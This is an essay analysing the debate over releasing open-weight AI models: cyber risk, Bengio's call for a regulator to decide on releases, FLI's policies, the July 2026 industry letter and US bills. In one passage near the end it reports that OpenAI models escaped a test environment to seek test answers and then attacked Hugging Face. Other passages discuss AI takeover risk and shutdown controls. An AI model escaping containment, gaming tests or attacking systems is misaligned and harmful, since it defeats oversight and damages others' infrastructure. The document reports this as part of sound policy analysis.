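Tests of a model's abilities don't measure the harm it causes in the world. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* makes the best case for calm. In it, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He had also written that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden leap in risk.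 He regarded the warnings about open models as a prediction that events could prove wrong.

Then, in what people called "Black October", a wave of disclosures revealed critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might not be the right word for the costly repairs ahead. He noted that researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build an attack on the Firefox browser that could steal a visitor's files. Finding a flaw is only one step towards harm, since an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

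Black October does not settle the argument, because a count of disclosed flaws does not show whether open or closed models found them, and disclosure is also how flaws get fixed. But a few quiet weeks after a release are weak evidence of safety. *Beyond the Binary* argues more generally that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far does not show that open models are safe. Most of the experience so far is with models much less capable than GLM-5.3.

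### What openness protects against

Defenders need capable models too, and a closed developer decides which defenders get its best model. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods within a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

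Both can be right about different defenders. A technology company with skilled staff may gain more from an open model than its attackers do, while a hospital running old software gains little until someone else fixes that software. Early access for selected defenders helps the hospital only if the fixes reach it before an equally capable open model is released. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable closed models. Attackers and defenders can both benefit from the lower cost.

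Open weights also support research that could make all AI safer. AISI uses them in some of its work on understanding models, even though it warns that releasing the weights of dangerous models creates a lasting risk. Better safety research could matter more than all the effects on crime if advanced AI might escape human control.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this argument in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that its newest model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt thought that publishing the weights of a model that clearly had this ability would cause many deaths on average across possible outcomes. But he thought it could also lower the risk of an AI takeover, by helping outside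 researchers study capable models and by showing the public what AI can do. He judged that this benefit could outweigh the deaths from misuse, so he did not favour a strong campaign against releasing models at that level of ability.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a release causes 50,000 expected deaths through misuse. If it also lowers the chance of a takeover that kills all 8 billion or so people by 0.001 percentage points, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, and on these numbers the release is worth it. But nobody can measure so small a change in the risk of takeover, or even be sure of its direction. Openness might raise that risk if it speeds up competition between developers, or if someone deliberately sets a powerful model against humanity, as Bengio fears. An increase of 0.001 points would add 80,000 expected deaths to the 50,000 from misuse.

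## Who should decide on a release: Bengio's testimony and FLI's policies

Experts disagree widely about the effects of releasing a frontier model, and the developer usually decides whether to release it. Bengio has argued since 2023 that a public authority should decide instead. FLI also wants outside control over advanced AI, though most of its proposals are not specifically about open weights.

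### Bengio's Senate testimony

In his July 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Bengio named four factors behind the harm an AI system can do, all of which governments can influence. The first was access, meaning who can use or alter the system and under what rules. The others were misalignment (a mismatch between the system's goals and what people intended), raw intellectual power, and the scope of its actions, such as whether it can use the internet or control weapons. On access, he pointed out that very few people may fly passenger jets, and only after showing skill and trustworthiness.

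Bengio proposed that beyond a "critical threshold of competency", only licensed people and organisations could obtain a trained model or its source code. This would rule out publishing the weights, but licensed organisations other than the developer, such as a university, could still hold a copy. He did not say where the threshold should lie or how to measure it. He recognised that licences could concentrate power in a few corporations, so he wanted a substantial fraction of the licence holders to be required to spread the benefits, through public funding or goals that serve the public worldwide.

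He went further that December, at a Senate forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) proposed treating a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer proved it safe, as regulators do with new drugs. The government could stop its development or deployment, and would hold an off-switch in case it turned out to be dangerous anyway. He also wrote that the decision to open-source a powerful frontier model should belong to "a regulator and not the CEO of a company".

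His main reason was enforcement. "Governments know where uranium is," he wrote, and he argued that they must also know where the most advanced models are and what people do with them. Governments were then planning to identify dangerous projects by how much computing power they used. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, required companies to report very large training runs, because only these produced the most capable models. Open release undermines this method because someone who downloads a frontier model skips the expensive part of training and can make the model more dangerous with a run too small to require reporting. Nobody could tell the government where all the copies were, either.

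The comparison with uranium is imperfect because uranium is scarce and inspectors can notice when some goes missing, whereas a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. This difference supports Bengio's view that control has to come before release, but it also means a single theft could defeat a licensing system.

### What changed after 2023

Bengio still thinks a public body should decide on releases, but the laws he hoped for have not been enacted. In his July 2023 testimony he praised Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which set broad objectives and left the details to regulations that officials could update quickly. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which Bengio also supported.

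He has also said more about the benefits of openness. In a July 2024 blog post answering critics of AI safety, he agreed that open science and open-source software had done great good, and argued for weighing the pros and cons of publishing weights as capabilities grow. In his 2025 talk for FAR.AI, he described open models as a way to share power.

In 2026 Bengio's examples changed because some of the abilities he had warned about now existed. Anthropic had just limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and the first companies it chose were all American. *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Bengio's complaint that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". Bengio asked about the companies and countries that had been left out, and called for an agency like the US Food and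 Drug Administration to oversee such decisions. His objection to private decisions therefore applies to withholding a model as well as to publishing one. But he also warned that open models could become even more dangerous than Mythos, since users can remove their safeguards.

### What FLI has asked for

FLI published its first policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*, a few weeks after its open letter of March 2023. In it, FLI called for outside audits, controls on access to computing power, national AI agencies and liability for harm. It also called for measures to prevent and track model leaks, citing Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers before someone posted it online.

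In Europe, FLI campaigned to bring general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The final Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test for serious dangers and reduce them, but do not need permission to publish. The European Commission can later ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

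Other FLI proposals would restrict open release without being aimed at it. In March 2025 FLI asked the White House to require an off-switch in all advanced AI systems, but a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. That month FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, published *Keep the Future Human*, an essay proposing limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for the most dangerous systems. Few companies would publish a model if they could be liable for what strangers did with it.

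The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the same ambiguity. None of its 33 principles mentions open weights. One requires that human operators be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly. An open model could comply if "operators" means whoever is running a copy, but not if it means the developer. Other principles could favour openness, including one against AI monopolies and another against letting companies influence the rules that govern them.

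FLI also grades nine companies on 37 indicators in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). One indicator is whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards, which publishers of open weights can hardly do. Seven outside experts assign the grades and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. In the summer 2026 edition, the companies best known for open models did badly. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F, while Anthropic came first with a C+.

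Openness is probably not the main reason for the low grades. xAI, whose strongest models are closed, also failed. The index's key recommendations to Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral include publishing a safety framework but not ending the release of weights. Its evidence on user privacy also covers whether customers can host a company's best model themselves, which would keep their data away from the developer.

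None of these documents is a position paper on open weights. FLI's support for SB 1047 and off-switches suggests that it would accept losing some open models for the sake of control, but this implied position is weaker than Bengio's explicit demand that a regulator decide on releases.

### Concentration of power

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought such control would be dangerous in itself. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect their companies. He told FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, on social media that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. If they succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI". According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks,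 an adviser to the Trump administration, similarly warned that greater scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release theirs.

Bengio also warned, in his December 2023 statement, that a single closed system far ahead of all others could leave democracy defenceless if an authoritarian government took it over, if it leaked, or if its developers lost control of it. He proposed setting up several government-funded, nonprofit frontier laboratories across liberal democracies. They would share information so that if one laboratory's AI went rogue, the others could help defend against it. Their boards might include independent academics and representatives of civil society and other countries.

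This would protect against domination by one company or government, but it would not give people an AI they can run without anyone's permission, which is what many want from open weights. An activist under an authoritarian government would gain little from a well-governed laboratory in Canada. Governments would also have to pay for several frontier models and keep paying as costs rose.

Sharing closed models more widely also makes leaks more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each organisation holding a model's weights has an independent 1% chance of having them stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five holders (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 40% with 50. One leak is enough to put the model in anyone's hands, so a licensing system that spread power widely might not keep the weights secret for long.

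The regulator could also abuse its power. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its model Fable 5, citing national security, within days of the model's release. The government later lifted the restrictions. It also asked OpenAI to stagger its next release to allow time for safety evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, and the White House was still working on a more systematic way to approve models. So the US government can already control the release of closed models, but it did so before it had settled the rules. The suspension was also possible only because Anthropic had not published the model's weights.

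### Developers in other countries

A national regulator can bind only the developers in its jurisdiction, and the best open models of 2026 are Chinese and well ahead of the best American one. A limit on open release that applied only in the United States would therefore have blocked models less capable than those anyone could already download. Such a limit would still matter if an American company wanted to publish a model as capable as the best closed ones.

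Bengio has always favored international agreement. In July 2023 he proposed a treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. National regulators would enforce minimum standards, and trade barriers would pressure countries that refused. In December he suggested excluding those countries from the AI supply chain. In a Bloomberg interview of June 2026, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, he described someone in one country using a dangerous model designed in another to attack a third. He wants China in any agreement, and thinks its models' lag of about six months does little to reduce the risk.

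Bengio argued in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that an agreement is in the rational interest of countries, including China, because each wants the others to follow some rules, as happened with nuclear weapons. The argument is most convincing for biological weapons, since a pandemic could reach any country. It is less convincing for hacking, because governments hack each other and may not want to give up the tools.

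A ban on open release would be easier to monitor than most arms control agreements. Open release is public by definition, so other countries would notice a violation almost at once. They might not be able to prove who was behind an anonymous leak, though, and they could not reverse it. Aguirre's limits on computing power would be harder to check, because a government can hide a training run, but they could stop a dangerous model before anyone trained it.

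### The July 2026 letter

These arguments became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese open model Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The industry responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 25 signatories at first and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, since more models mean more demand for its chips.

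The signatories accept much of the first premise. They write that developers can't control weights after release, and that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Bengio would make developers prove that a potentially dangerous model is safe, whereas the signatories would wait for evidence of harm. However, restrictions adopted after a published model has caused harm can apply only to later models.

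They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and they had a recent example. On 16 July Hugging Face, which signed the letter, announced that an autonomous attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI then revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test environment to look for answers to a test, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes. The incident is a good argument against trusting closed developers, but it doesn't show that publishing those models would have been safer. Bengio's regulator would also oversee closed models.

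Anthropic did not sign. In a company statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. Instead, he wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thought China would have to be included, and might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons. His proposal resembles Bengio's, but he would use the tests to determine whether open models are riskier.

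Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, was unpersuaded. In the headline of Masnick (2026), *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, he goes on to accuse the company of wanting to ban everything that makes them good. Whether the tests would amount to a ban depends largely on what they require. If a model with dangerous knowledge had to keep its safeguards after determined fine-tuning, no current method would let it pass, so the test would in effect ban open models with such knowledge. A test of what the model can do with its safeguards removed would still allow the release of models that lack the dangerous knowledge.

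The Center for AI Safety answered the letter without calling for a ban. It disputed the letter's claim about defence, arguing that attackers generally have the advantage. AI could help develop a vaccine after someone released a deadly pathogen, but many people would die before it was ready. Amodei made the same point about biology. The argument is weaker for software, which defenders can sometimes fix within days.

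The blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to AI safety, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights. He knew of none that made the issue central to its activism. A few had proposed policies that would rule out open models, but they treated this as collateral damage. His account broadly fits FLI's record but fits Bengio less well, since Bengio has asked for a regulator to decide on open releases in particular.

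Alexander himself is neutral, for political reasons. He expects governments to ignore warnings about open models and then react strongly to the first serious attack. He argues that early attacks will probably be small enough to survive, because AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. He therefore thinks safety advocates should save their influence for the risk of an AI takeover, which might come without warning. He admits that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no small attack before a large one. A ban after the first attack would also leave every earlier model in circulation, including any with undiscovered abilities, so his strategy works only if none of those models can already enable a much worse attack.

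### Bills before Congress

Congress has begun to consider giving the government some of the powers that Bengio asked for. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend the development or use of models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Center for AI Safety. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to throttle or fully shut down the systems it covers. Like SB 1047's shutdown clause, it raises the question of whether the duty extends to copies that other people hold.

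By 4 December Congress was considering three major proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). For open weights, the timing of the decision matters most. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is close to what Bengio proposed in 2023 and would work for open models if the act covered them. A power to suspend a model after release could stop the developer from hosting it or publishing the next version, but could not recall copies already downloaded. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An open developer's liability would depend on whether it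 remained responsible for copies that others had altered.
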